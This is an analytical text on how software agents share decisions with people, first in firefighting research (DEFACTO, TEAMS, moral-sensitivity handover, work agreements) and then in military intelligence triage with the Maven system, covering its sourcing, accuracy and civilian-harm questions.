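A fire spreads while the commander decides what to do, so fire services have a stronger reason than bomb squads to let software make some decisions. One kind of agent helps the incident commander, the officer in charge at the scene, assign engines and crews to fires. She may have more units than she can direct. Another kind controls a robot that enters a burning or contaminated building. The robot's operator may have only one machine to direct but see very little through the smoke.

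### Assigning fire engines

The University of Southern California built DEFACTO, a prototype, for incident commanders. The US Department of Homeland Security funded the research through a university centre that studies terrorism. *The Future of Disaster Response* (Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, 2005) describes the scenario behind DEFACTO, in which somebody shoots down an airliner near Los Angeles airport and the wreckage starts fires across a built-up area.

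Each fire engine has a proxy, a program that represents it and works out with the other proxies which engine should go where. The proxies make most of these decisions themselves and refer only key ones to people. For example, a proxy could let a firefighter decide whether to accept a rescue inside a burning building, since she would have to go in.

Schurr and colleagues tested four ways of assigning engines in a simulated city, where fires spread to nearby buildings unless engines put them out:

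- **Agents only:** the proxies make every assignment.
- **Human only:** every assignment goes straight to the human.
- **Individual referral:** each proxy passes on the tasks that its own engine cannot take immediately.
- **Team referral:** the human receives a task only after the whole team of proxies has failed to assign it.

Three volunteers each tried the three methods that involve a human, with 4, 6 and 10 engines. Each volunteer did every combination three times, for a total of 27 runs of 15 minutes. The score was the number of buildings saved.

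With four engines, the teams that included a human did better than the agents alone, but with ten, the agents alone beat every other method for two of the three volunteers. The agents improved steadily as they received more engines. Under the two referral methods, two volunteers saved fewer buildings with six engines than with four, but their results recovered with ten.

Schurr and colleagues explain the general pattern with a model that extends the earlier transfer-of-control calculation from one agent to a team. In this model, the human makes better decisions than the agents but starts later and can direct only a limited number of engines. In each time slot, the team gains points for the quality of its decisions and loses one point for every unfinished task.

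The following numbers are illustrative. A decision is worth 10 points if the commander makes it and 2 if the agents do. The mission lasts ten time slots, the commander starts in the third, and she can direct at most five engines. The table shows how many points each method gains over leaving every fire alone, assuming the engines never run out of fires.

| Fire engines | Agents only | Commander only |
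|---|---|---|
| 4 | 300 | 432 |
| 6 | 450 | 540 |
| 10 | 750 | 540 |

Each engine gains 108 points when the commander directs it and 75 when the agents do. The commander therefore does better until there are eight engines, when the points lost on engines she cannot direct outweigh the benefit of her better judgement.

This model does not explain why two extra engines made some volunteers do worse. A commander who ignored the extra engines should still do as well as before. Schurr and colleagues left this question for later research. A longer list of tasks may have distracted these volunteers from engines they had been directing well.

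They propose choosing the method according to the person and the size of the team. The system would compare how well a commander and the agents each do with four engines, then use the result to decide how much to involve her when there are more. In extreme cases, it would exclude her. This conflicts with the Army Research Laboratory's rule that the agent stays subordinate. A commander could get much the same benefit by delegating routine assignments to the agents herself, while keeping the power to recall an engine.

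The experiment shows that human direction can make a team perform worse, but three volunteers are too few to show how often this happens. Every run also started with the same fires, so the volunteers could learn the layout.

The volunteers also had only a flat map, although DEFACTO can show the scene in 3D. In a separate test, 20 people who knew the university campus took an average of 17.1 seconds to find a building in the 3D view and 29.3 seconds on the map. After seeing two burning buildings in 3D, 90 percent changed which engines they had sent. The test used still pictures, so it could not show whether the new assignments would have saved more buildings.

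### Driving a robot through smoke

The Rotterdam fire brigade already sends robots into buildings that are too dangerous for firefighters. Firefighters still operate most such robots by remote control, according to Verhagen's doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026). The robots' thermal cameras and temperature sensors help a commander decide whether to send people in, but a remotely driven robot does not take part in that decision.

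Verhagen asked firefighters what they wanted from a more capable robot. Their highest priority was more autonomous navigation, because steering by camera is hard in smoke. But they did not want a fully autonomous robot, and they were content to recognise doors and victims themselves.

He therefore built TEAMS, a system in which the robot and its operator choose each destination together. The robot maps its surroundings with a laser scanner, and the operator marks doors, victims and obstacles on the map. Software scores possible next destinations using 22 rules based on the firefighters' advice. For example, a place scores very high if the robot can reach it quickly and it is close to both a door and a victim. The operator sees the three best destinations, with a chart of the reasons, and picks one, and the robot drives there by itself. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the choice of destination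 is at level 3, while the driving is much more automated.

Verhagen compared TEAMS with remote control in a small course with cardboard boxes for walls and waste bins for victims. He blurred the robot's camera image to imitate smoke. The four people who tried both systems in person liked TEAMS very much, but another 26 people who watched videos rated it worse than remote control for workload, situational awareness and ease of use.

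Verhagen had predicted that the video viewers would prefer TEAMS. They may have noticed the pauses while the operator marked the map and chose a destination, but not felt how tiring it is to steer using a blurred picture. Four favourable opinions are not strong evidence either, and none of these people was driving a robot through a real fire.

### When the operator is struggling

DEFACTO's designers wanted to choose a method to suit each commander's skill. Researchers at ISAE-SUPAERO, an aerospace university in Toulouse, want software to also respond to the operator's condition during the mission. In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Automated Agents Teaming*, Chanel, Roy and colleagues (2020) argue that designers too often assume the human can always take over when a robot fails. But an operator may be tired, overloaded or too absorbed in one task to notice an alarm.

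The test is a computer game in which a human and a robot have ten minutes to put out as many fires as possible. The robot can drive itself or let the human drive. It needs water and battery power, and the mission ends if it overheats. The human must also keep filling a leaking water tank on the ground, so she has work to do even when the robot drives itself.

People played more than a thousand missions online, and laboratory volunteers each played four while wearing eye-tracking and heart-monitoring equipment. More automation seemed to help players with low scores and harm those with high scores. This fits the DEFACTO result that the best division of work depends partly on the person.

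Software could distinguish high-scoring from low-scoring missions with 74 percent accuracy, using eye movements, heart activity, mouse clicks and keystrokes. The researchers plan to use such measurements to decide who drives. Because the software cannot observe the operator's mental state directly, it would estimate the likelihood that she is struggling and update that estimate with each new measurement.

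A single warning from software that is 74 percent accurate is not enough to act on. Suppose an operator struggles 30 percent of the time, and the software judges her state correctly 74 percent of the time whether or not she is struggling. After one warning, the probability that she is struggling is only about 55 percent. It rises to 78 percent after two warnings and 91 percent after three, if the errors are independent. The errors probably are not independent, because an unusually fast heartbeat could cause several false warnings in a row.

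If the robot took over after the first warning, it would therefore take control from a capable operator 45 percent of the time. The game's results suggest that capable operators are the ones automation harms. A safer design would start by offering to take over, or by relieving the operator of a minor task such as filling the tank.

Chanel and colleagues had not tested automatic switching with people when they published. During data collection, the game changed drivers at random to produce a representative and balanced data set. They had tried a simpler use of eye tracking in an earlier search-and-rescue simulation. The software took into account whether the operator seemed available before asking her to identify a target. If she was busy, the robots could identify it themselves, with a greater risk of error.

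Operators in that experiment did better at a second task, memorising digits, and the robots' overall mission score stayed about the same. The experiment supports choosing a better moment to ask. But because the researchers invented the accuracy figures for both human and robot identification, it cannot show how many extra mistakes a real team would accept to get fewer interruptions.

### Decisions about people's lives

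An operator may be willing to let a robot choose a corridor but not decide whether a firefighter should risk her life for a victim. Verhagen tested agents that estimate how morally sensitive a decision is and hand it to a human if the estimate is high enough.

The decisions were whether to search for victims or fight the fire, whether to put out a fire or evacuate a victim first, and whether to send firefighters in to find the fire's source or rescue someone. Experts from the Rotterdam fire brigade suggested which facts mattered most. Another 54 people then rated how morally sensitive various situations were. For sending in a firefighter to rescue a victim, their ratings led to this formula:

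M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91C − 0.48D

M is moral sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 6, and R is the number of minutes until the building may collapse. C is 1 if the temperature is below the safety limit and 0 if it is above. D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 otherwise.

Verhagen used the formulas in two agents. The more cautious agent handed over any decision that scored above 3.5, while the more autonomous one handed over only those above 5.0. The table shows the rescue formula applied to a victim far from the source of the fire.

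| Minutes until collapse | Temperature | M | Cautious agent | More autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Above the limit | 2.97 | Decides itself | Decides itself |
| 40 | Below the limit | 2.56 | Decides itself | Decides itself |
| 40 | Above the limit | 4.47 | Asks the human | Decides itself |
| 20 | Above the limit | 5.47 | Asks the human | Asks the human |

In the third case, the more autonomous agent decides whether to send a firefighter into a dangerously hot building that may collapse in 40 minutes. The human can take the decision back, but only if she notices in time.

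Verhagen chose the two limits because the survey suggested that, at a score of about 4.2, people became uncomfortable with an agent deciding. That point reflects what people will accept, not whether the human would decide better. In the munitions example, the agent asked when an answer was likely to prevent more harm than the delay caused. A fire brigade would probably want both rules, so that the agent asks when it is likely to be wrong and when the decision belongs to a human however accurate the agent is.

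In the experiment, 72 people recruited from Verhagen's university and personal contacts worked with both agents to rescue victims from a simulated office building. The cautious agent handed them about 71 percent of decisions, and the more autonomous one about 19 percent. Participants found the cautious agent more ethical and trustworthy, but not significantly more competent, and they less often changed its choice of who should decide.

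Verhagen concludes that people prefer to be more involved, but the evidence for a conscious preference is weaker than that suggests, because only 38 participants noticed that the agents differed. Of these, 22 preferred the cautious agent and 11 preferred the more autonomous one.

He also compared three explanations. All participants saw the moral-sensitivity score, but some also saw how much each fact had contributed to it, and others saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option. Those who saw the consequences took more decisions back from the agents, especially when the more autonomous agent kept a highly sensitive decision. The overall effect was small but plausible, because a statement that the firefighter may be trapped gives an operator a clearer reason to step in than a chart showing that temperature added to the score.

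But explanations did not solve the problem. When the more autonomous agent kept decisions that scored between 4.2 and 5.0, participants took back only about 27 percent of them on average. If a fire brigade wants a human to make a certain kind of decision, the agent should hand it over automatically instead of relying on her to take it back.

### Measuring meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is the requirement that humans stay in control of an autonomous system and morally responsible for what it does. One condition is that at least one person who designs or works with the system understands both its capabilities and her own responsibility. An operator with a stop button would not meet this condition if she did not know when to press it.

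Verhagen asked five experts how to measure such control in a firefighting team. They regarded it as a matter of degree and advised against setting a pass mark. They also warned that a single result does not show whether the human was in control, since an uncontrolled robot may succeed by luck and a human in full control may make a mistake. It is more informative to count how often the human fails to step in when necessary over many simulated missions.

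He then adapted an existing method that scores several aspects of control and takes the lowest score as the result. The aspects are how much control the human exercises, how involved she is, how well she understands the robot, how well she intervenes, and how well she understands her moral responsibility. Some scores come from questionnaires, and others from pausing the simulation to ask the operator what is happening or from recording what she does.

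Verhagen gives the example of an overloaded operator who scores 4 for understanding the robot but 0 for intervening, so her overall score is 0. An inexperienced operator scores 2 each for understanding the robot, intervening and understanding her responsibility, so her overall score is 2. The overloaded operator has less control, but her problem may be easier to fix because the robot could send her fewer messages, while the inexperienced operator needs to improve in three areas.

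In the experiment with 72 participants, the average score was about 51 percent with the cautious agent and 47 percent with the more autonomous one. Poor understanding of the agent was the most common reason for a low score.

Part of the difference between the agents may come from how Verhagen scored interventions. The cautious agent handed over every decision above its limit, so a participant who never intervened still received full marks for interventions. With the more autonomous agent, such a participant lost marks for every decision she should have taken back. This scoring is fair if the aim is to measure the whole arrangement, but it does not show that people were more attentive with the cautious agent.

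### Agreements made before the fire

Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026) argue in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* that meaningful control also depends on when people decide and how much time they have to think. Under time pressure, people consider fewer facts, and stress can make them stick with their first choice. Experts often have good rules of thumb for such situations, but they still have to notice when a rule doesn't fit.

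Neerincx and colleagues recommend deciding in advance when humans should step in, and using work agreements to settle how humans and agents share information and tasks. They based this advice on published research and two expert workshops, not on a trial of the guidelines.

A work agreement states what one member of a team must, may or must not do, and to whom it owes that commitment. *Designing Adjustable Work Agreements for Hybrid Intelligent Disaster Management* (Leijnse, 2021) develops such agreements for a firefighter stopping a chemical leak while the weather changes. They cover whom the agent notifies, what kind of notification it sends, and whether a robot takes over the firefighter's task.

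The same method can reserve a choice about whom to rescue for a human. Suppose a firefighter is closing a valve at a chemical plant. Before she goes in, she, her team leader and the agent's operator set these rules:

| Who is bound | Commitment to | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Firefighter and team leader | It must warn both if gas may reach the firefighter within ten minutes. |
| Agent | Team leader | It may send a robot to close the valve if the firefighter has to leave. |
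| Agent | Team leader | It must not choose whom to rescue first. |
| Team leader | Firefighter | She must make that choice within one minute, or the firefighter makes it. |

The wind changes, and the agent forecasts that gas will reach the valve in eight minutes. It warns both women and sends the robot to the valve as the firefighter leaves. A drone then finds a child in an office and an unconscious worker in a shed. The firefighter has time to reach only one of them before the gas arrives.

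The agent reports where the victims are, how long it would take to reach each, and how uncertain the gas forecast is. It does not recommend either rescue. The team leader knows that a second crew is approaching the shed, so she sends the firefighter to the child. If the radio had failed, the firefighter would have made the choice herself after a minute, and the agent still could not have made it.

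The second rule has a weakness. The robot on its way to the valve might be the only machine that could carry breathing equipment to the worker. Sending it away would then affect who could be saved, even though the agent never formally chose between victims. The team's agreement about moral decisions should therefore also require the agent to ask before it commits anything a rescue may need, including equipment and time.

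A rule that always gives certain choices to a human is easier to remember than a moral-sensitivity score, but it fits fewer circumstances. A team could combine the two by applying the rule to those choices and using a score for the rest.

Leijnse collected the views of 13 professional firefighters and 11 researchers, and ran a computer simulation of her design. She concludes, based on expert opinion, that notifications tailored to each user would probably improve performance. She did not measure whether real teams made better or faster decisions with the agreements.

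### Cleaning a contaminated building

Robots can also keep people away from chemical, biological or radiological contamination. Dstl reported a trial in an empty shopping unit, where robots had to find their way around, detect contamination, take samples and clean surfaces. The UK's environment department, Defra, funded the trial because it leads the clean-up after such incidents.

The equipment included a drone that could swab surfaces and spray decontaminant. Another company, Createc, controlled a drone, a robot dog and four-wheeled vehicles with the same software. Its vehicles work autonomously but can switch to remote control. According to Dstl, they can climb stairs, open car doors and use tools.

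An operator who takes over only to free a vehicle stuck on a staircase shares the driving with the software. She also shares the decisions about contamination if she and the software work out together where to sample and what the results mean.

Those decisions matter because a clean sample doesn't show whether the places the robot did not swab are clean. Suppose 10 percent of the surfaces in a shop are contaminated and the robot swabs 20 random points. Even if every test is accurate, the robot has about a 12 percent chance of missing the contamination entirely. An operator who knows which surfaces customers touch could choose some of the points, while the software spreads the others across the room.

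Dstl described the trial as a way to bridge the gap between research and operations, but published no figures for missed contamination, cleaning time or how often operators had to take over. Defra would need the figures for missed contamination to judge whether a robot's samples are good enough for a human to decide that the shop can reopen.

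## How do agents sort intelligence, and what is left for the analyst?

An official deciding whether a decontaminated shop can reopen knows only about the places the robot swabbed. Intelligence analysts have the same problem on a much larger scale, because they will never look at most of what their own side collects. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Maxar's chief technology officer told the institute in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review the pictures the company's satellites took in a single day.

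Software therefore does much of the first sorting. An agent's sorting can cause harm indirectly, because an analyst cannot warn anyone about a missile launcher if its picture is so far down the queue that she never opens it.

### How a picture passes through triage

Suppose a satellite photographs a covered lorry beside a barn on a farm road. The cover may hide hay or a missile launcher. The table shows how a simplified triage system processes the picture.

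| Stage | What happens | The software's part | The human's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | The satellite photographs this road and not the port | Recommends where to look next | Decides the priorities |
| Detection | A program draws a box round the lorry and labels it "possible launcher" | Filters out pictures in which it finds nothing | Confirms or rejects the label, if she sees it |
| Matching | The system links the lorry to a radio call from the same valley | Recommends which reports belong together | Decides whether the link is real |
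| Ranking | The lorry becomes item 900 of about 2,000 | Filters out whatever the analysts have no time to reach | Decides what counts as urgent |
| Summary | A language model writes three sentences about the lorry | Recommends a reading of the evidence | Checks the draft against the originals |
| Release | The summary goes to a commander, and perhaps to an ally | Recommends who may receive it, or sends it automatically | Usually approves it |

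The analyst makes her clearest decisions late in this sequence, about items that have passed the earlier filters. Ranking looks like level 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer narrows the options and the human picks one. For items she doesn't reach before her shift ends, ranking is closer to level 8, because she could scroll down to them but nothing prompts her to.

In 2025, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth headed the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite pictures. In an interview on Audioboom, he described computer vision as an algorithm that goes through the imagery, triages it and cues a human to look.

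### What a ranking leaves unseen

The order of the queue matters when analysts don't have time to check every flagged picture. Suppose satellites and drones deliver 100,000 pictures in one day, of which 50 show a launcher. A detector flags 90 percent of the launchers, but also 2 percent of the harmless pictures. That makes 45 correct flags and 1,999 false ones, so only about one flag in 45 is right. The analysts have 40 hours between them and need three minutes for each picture, so they can check only 800 of the 2,044 flagged pictures.

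The detector's high-confidence flags cover 30 launchers and 300 harmless objects, and its low-confidence flags cover 15 launchers and 1,699 harmless objects. The table shows how many launchers the analysts would see on average, assuming they recognise every launcher they look at.

| What the analysts look at | Launchers seen | Launchers flagged but not reached | Launchers never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
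| 800 pictures at random, with no detector | 0.4 | n/a | n/a |
| 800 flags in random order | 17.6 | 27.4 | 5 |
| 800 flags, highest confidence first | 34.1 | 10.9 | 5 |
| 1,600 flags, highest confidence first | 41.1 | 3.9 | 5 |

The detector is worth having, since without it the analysts would usually see no launchers. But even with the queue in the best order, they miss about 16. The detector fails to flag five of these, and the other 11 are still in the queue when the shift ends, so none of the misses comes from an analyst disagreeing with the software. A buyer who knew only that the detector finds 90 percent of launchers would not realise that the analysts see only 68 percent.

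The launchers at the bottom of the queue probably look unusual, because a detector tends to be least confident about objects that look unlike its training pictures. If the enemy starts hiding launchers under hay, most of the 15 low-confidence launchers may be hidden ones. The analysts would then see every high-confidence launcher but only about 27 percent of the low-confidence ones. If developers retrain the detector on what the analysts confirm, it will learn mostly from ordinary launchers, and the gap between the two groups may widen.

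Checking the unflagged pictures for launchers the detector missed is impractical, because only five of the 97,956 show one. For an even chance of finding at least one, analysts would have to look at almost 12,700 pictures, which would take more than 630 hours. It takes less work to add pictures of known launchers, some of them disguised, to the stream and record where they end up in the queue. This tests the detector and the ranking together, but only against disguises the testers have thought of.

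A ranking by confidence also doesn't account for how much each item matters. Suppose a supply convoy leaves tonight, and 60 of the low-confidence flags lie along its road. Five of them are launchers. If the analyst can review those 60 before the other low-confidence flags, she finds all five in three hours. Sixty low-confidence flags taken at random would contain about half a launcher on average. To put the flags along the road first, she needs to know about the convoy, which isn't in the detector's data, and she needs a way to change the order.

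### How Maven grew

The US military's Maven programme uses this kind of triage on a large scale. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help with drone video. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching it for small anomalies. According to CSIS, some drones had filmed around the clock before Maven without anyone reviewing the footage. Maven's engineers thought software could go through the video and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared.

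Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* distinguishes two related products now called "Maven". NGA Maven analyses pictures and video. The Maven Smart System is a wider platform that combines those detections with other data.

According to CSIS, in 2024 the Smart System drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East. It puts their data on one map and marks possible targets in drone or satellite video with a yellow box. A user can confirm or reject the label, select the target and compare the time, distance and fuel for each aircraft or weapon that could strike it. The software ranks these options, much as IMPACT recommends a vehicle. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.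 Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting the data.

The Smart System spread quickly. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a contract to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By March 2026 every combatant command used it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) describes its extension to logistics, supply chains and budgets. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

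### Where Maven's figures come from

Most of the well-known figures about Maven come from the Pentagon or Palantir, and the sources that repeat them cite no outside test.

Sources give different numbers of Maven users. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, gave a figure of 20,000 active users of NGA Maven in May 2025. CSIS gives a similar figure for the Maven Smart System and estimates that it has grown to roughly 80,000, based on Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months. Stanley told Congress in May 2026 that there were over 50,000. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that in September another Pentagon official, James Mazol, put the number at 50,000 in January and more than 100,000 by September. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the officials counted different things or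 Stanley used an old number. They measure how widely people use Maven and don't show how well it works.

The claim that about 20 people using Maven can match a cell of 2,000 goes back at least to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a Georgetown University policy brief. Probasco writes that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 staff that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war. Her evidence was interviews and one development exercise that her team attended in June 2023. She does not define "performance" or describe a side-by-side test. The 20 people also worked in exercises, while the larger cell fought a war, and at least 21 software companies helped develop the system the 20 used. By May 2025 Whitworth was saying that the small team could "match and even exceed" the larger one.

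The figure of 1,000 recommendations an hour began as an aim. Probasco writes that Army leaders "hope" to reach 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target, and Whitworth also called the figure a vision. But Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* presents nominating up to 1,000 targets as a current capability of Maven.

The figure of 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 Iran campaign is better sourced. Defense One (2026) traced it to fact sheets and statements from Central Command and other US units in March. But it counts the targets US forces struck, not those Maven found. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the campaign followed months and in some cases years of planning against the targets, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*.

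The later totals suggest that this preparation mattered a great deal. The 48-hour figure comes from a Central Command fact sheet reported in WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, the 96-hour figure from Terrill, and the 38-day total from a White House account cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

| Time since the campaign began | Targets struck in total | Approximate pace since the previous row |
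|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 1,000 a day |
| 48 hours | More than 1,250 | 250 a day |
| 96 hours | More than 2,000 | 375 a day |
| 38 days | More than 13,000 | 320 a day |

The first day's total probably owes more to a prepared list, and to the aircraft and missiles ready to use it, than to Maven's speed. If Maven had set the pace, the second day should have looked more like the first. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Smart System. The head of Central Command described the operation as nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The two claims are far apart, even allowing for different ways of measuring scale.

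Claims about the speed of the software itself are harder to check. GZERO Media (2026) cites Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, as saying that it could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. Her book attributes a fivefold gain to an unnamed NGA official, so this may be the same claim. In his statement to Congress, Stanley says both that Maven cut targeting from "days into seconds" and that it cut the time to synchronise targeting from weeks to hours. He may have meant different parts of the process, but he gives no data for either claim. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in April that the Pentagon and Palantir had declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

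### What "no human hands" means

Whitworth was describing a practice already in use when he made his remark about "no human hands" at a technology fair on 3 June 2025 (Freedberg, 2025). NGA labels some of its products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) so that commanders and the president know what they are looking at.

He said that such a product was "100 percent machine-generated", but also that the label distinguishes between software analysing the picture and software only sending the product out. The second case is much less worrying, because an analyst may have studied the picture first. He added that targeting, warning and safe navigation may still need a human to check the model's work.

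A commander can tell from the label which products to question, but the label doesn't include an error rate. It also applies only to what NGA releases, so a picture that the software ranks too low to become a product never gets a label.

### Speed, accuracy and civilian deaths

Whitworth also said that NGA receives millions of detections a day. At ten seconds each, reviewing one million would take nearly 2,800 hours, or about 350 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Most detections must therefore go without a careful look, so it matters how often they are right.

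NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* reports that Maven's models have improved to meet or exceed human performance in finding and classifying objects. But according to press reports of tests with the 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. It did worse outside the deserts that dominated its training images. The models may have improved since those tests, but the agency gives no test results to support its claim.

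Detection software can find more objects than analysts even if it is less accurate, because it can watch all the footage. Suppose analysts recognise 84 percent of objects but have time to watch only a tenth of the footage. They would find about 8 percent of all the objects, while software that watches everything and recognises 60 percent would find 60 percent. The tenth is an invented figure, and the comparison leaves out false alarms, which can kill people in targeting.

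Shabibi's (2026) investigation for The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. US strikes and civilian deaths in Somalia rose after the US introduced Maven there, which counts against the claim that AI had made strikes safer. But changes in US policy also contributed to the rise, according to Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, so the timing alone doesn't show that the software was to blame.

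The same investigation describes one case from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle carrying a farm worker and two friends. A ground commander called in an attack, which killed the friends, and the worker lost his arm. Maven had apparently worked as intended by detecting a vehicle, but the detection could not show who was inside, so someone still had to find that out.

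A strike on a primary school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war raises questions about the matching stage. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, mostly children. It cites a Bloomberg report that attributed the strike to flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI, and said that some Central Command personnel had depended too heavily on Maven to select targets. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

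Both accounts could be true, because software can accurately pass on a record that is years out of date. At Minab, a wall had separated the school from the neighbouring military compound for years. A triage system could reduce this risk by showing the date of the newest picture beside each target and not ranking a building highly if the picture is old. An analyst would still have to look at the new picture.

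### What language-model agents add

Language models can answer questions about a lorry that computer vision can only label, and they can also read text. Terrill reports, citing officials, that Maven processes about six million pages of text a day. A person reading two pages a minute would need 50,000 hours to read one day's text.

Suppose an analyst asks a language-model agent whether the lorry by the barn is a launcher. The agent can search older pictures of the road, intercepted calls and informants' reports at the same time. It finds a report that a launcher arrived on Tuesday, and a picture from Wednesday that shows only a tractor. It has to decide whether the report is wrong, the launcher was under cover, or the launcher came later. Then it drafts a paragraph for the analyst to check.

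CSIS describes several such tools in the Smart System. One lets users analyse documents they have uploaded, another provides assistants with access to military data, and a third helps decide what the US may share with allies. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, said language models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. Palantir's public demonstrations show similar uses, but they are not evidence of accuracy because the seller prepared them.

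The agent's hardest task is weighing the sources. Suppose the chance that the lorry is a launcher starts at 10 percent, and an informant's report is four times as likely if the lorry is a launcher than if it is not. The report raises the chance to about 31 percent. A second, independent report of the same quality raises it to 64 percent. But if the second report merely repeats the first, the chance should stay at 31 percent. An agent that counts both would wrongly move the lorry up the queue, and the error would be easy to miss because the agent's summary would read just as smoothly. The analyst can catch it only if the draft shows where each report came from.

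Anthropic's Claude was the first leading model available on the classified networks Maven uses. Defense One (2026) points out that Claude was one component of a larger system, although some accounts of the Iran war gave it a central part in the military's decisions. In 2026 Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon "any lawful use" of Claude, and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using it within six months. Changing models requires new testing, because another model may give the same reports different weight.

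In an outside test reported by IBTimes UK in November 2026, the evaluation company Vals asked current models to mark military targets on public satellite photographs from 2024 and 2025 of the Minab school and the compound next to it. Vals counted a mark on the school as an error. Claude Opus 5.5 made this error in 69 percent of the trials in which Vals said the pictures were real, more often than any other model tested. Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

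This is a poor result on a very important task, but it does not measure Maven's error rate. The models had only a few photographs, without an intelligence agency's other sources, and the request implied that there were targets to find. The test does not show that any of these models contributed to the real strike. It also did not cover searching, comparing and summarising text, which is most of what language models add to triage. Giving trained analysts the same photographs would help show how much of the difficulty comes from the task itself.

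### A teammate at the border

Border officers also lack the time to search every lorry fully. US Customs and Border Protection already uses its Automated Targeting System to score cargo for risk, which helps officers choose shipments to inspect. An officer using these scores has much the same problem as the analyst with a ranked queue.

In *Human Machine Teaming*, Cook, Fallon and colleagues (2021) at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory imagine a fuller partnership. Their Border Inspection Teammate System (BITS) is a concept presented in slides, with no reported trial. In their scenario, a lorry arrives at a border crossing, and one officer questions the driver while two others examine the trailer. BITS checks the driver's papers against several agencies' databases and reviews weigh-station video, traffic and weather along the route.

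BITS then recommends an extra search, and the team leader agrees. BITS compares X-ray images with those from thousands of similar lorries, shows the officers which areas they have missed, and coaches one of them in using a new radiation detector. An officer notices something suspicious and tells the team leader, who asks the driver more questions and finds that his story doesn't make sense. She considers what she has learned from BITS and her officers, and decides to detain him and search the whole vehicle.

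This would be a joint decision, because BITS contributes evidence and the officers contribute what they see and hear. It would also continue during the inspection, so a new finding could change what everyone does next, which a risk score issued before the lorry arrives does not allow.

The slides describe a police scenario in which an officer hands over driving to a digital assistant. The assistant watches drone video of a fight, detects a gun and asks to drive so that the officer can study the footage. She agrees, and the assistant explains what led it to detect a gun and highlights it on the video.

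Under the design guidelines in the slides, a machine teammate should be able to take direction flexibly, including new goals. But in all three scenarios, the people accept whatever the machine proposes. Nobody tells BITS that a database is out of date, or tells the police assistant that the supposed gun is a telephone. Such corrections would be the most useful cases to design and test, because a machine that works well only when people accept its proposals offers little more than a ranked list.

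### Whether the analyst can change the result

An analyst shares a decision with an agent if she can question its advice, correct its mistakes and redirect its work while there is still time. Maven lets analysts do each of these to some extent.

The analyst can ask a language-model assistant about the data, but CSIS does not describe how she would learn why one detection ranks above another. The reason a language model gives may not be the real one. Controlled English would let her read the rule that connected two reports.

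When the analyst rejects a wrong label, she fixes that item at once, but fixing the detector takes longer. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it, within a programme that ran in 90-day cycles. Whitworth said in 2025 that another NGA system could train a new model in the field in hours or days. Both ways of fixing the detector depend on someone noticing the problem, and the analyst can't see that a launcher was missed if it never appears on her screen.

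Someone therefore has to keep measuring errors after the software enters service. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, and officials on three of them didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon division responsible for this kind of guidance had filled only three of its ten posts. User training is also short, with a standard eight-hour operator course planned, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*. Eight hours may be enough to learn the screens, but probably not to learn which kinds of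 target the detector tends to miss.

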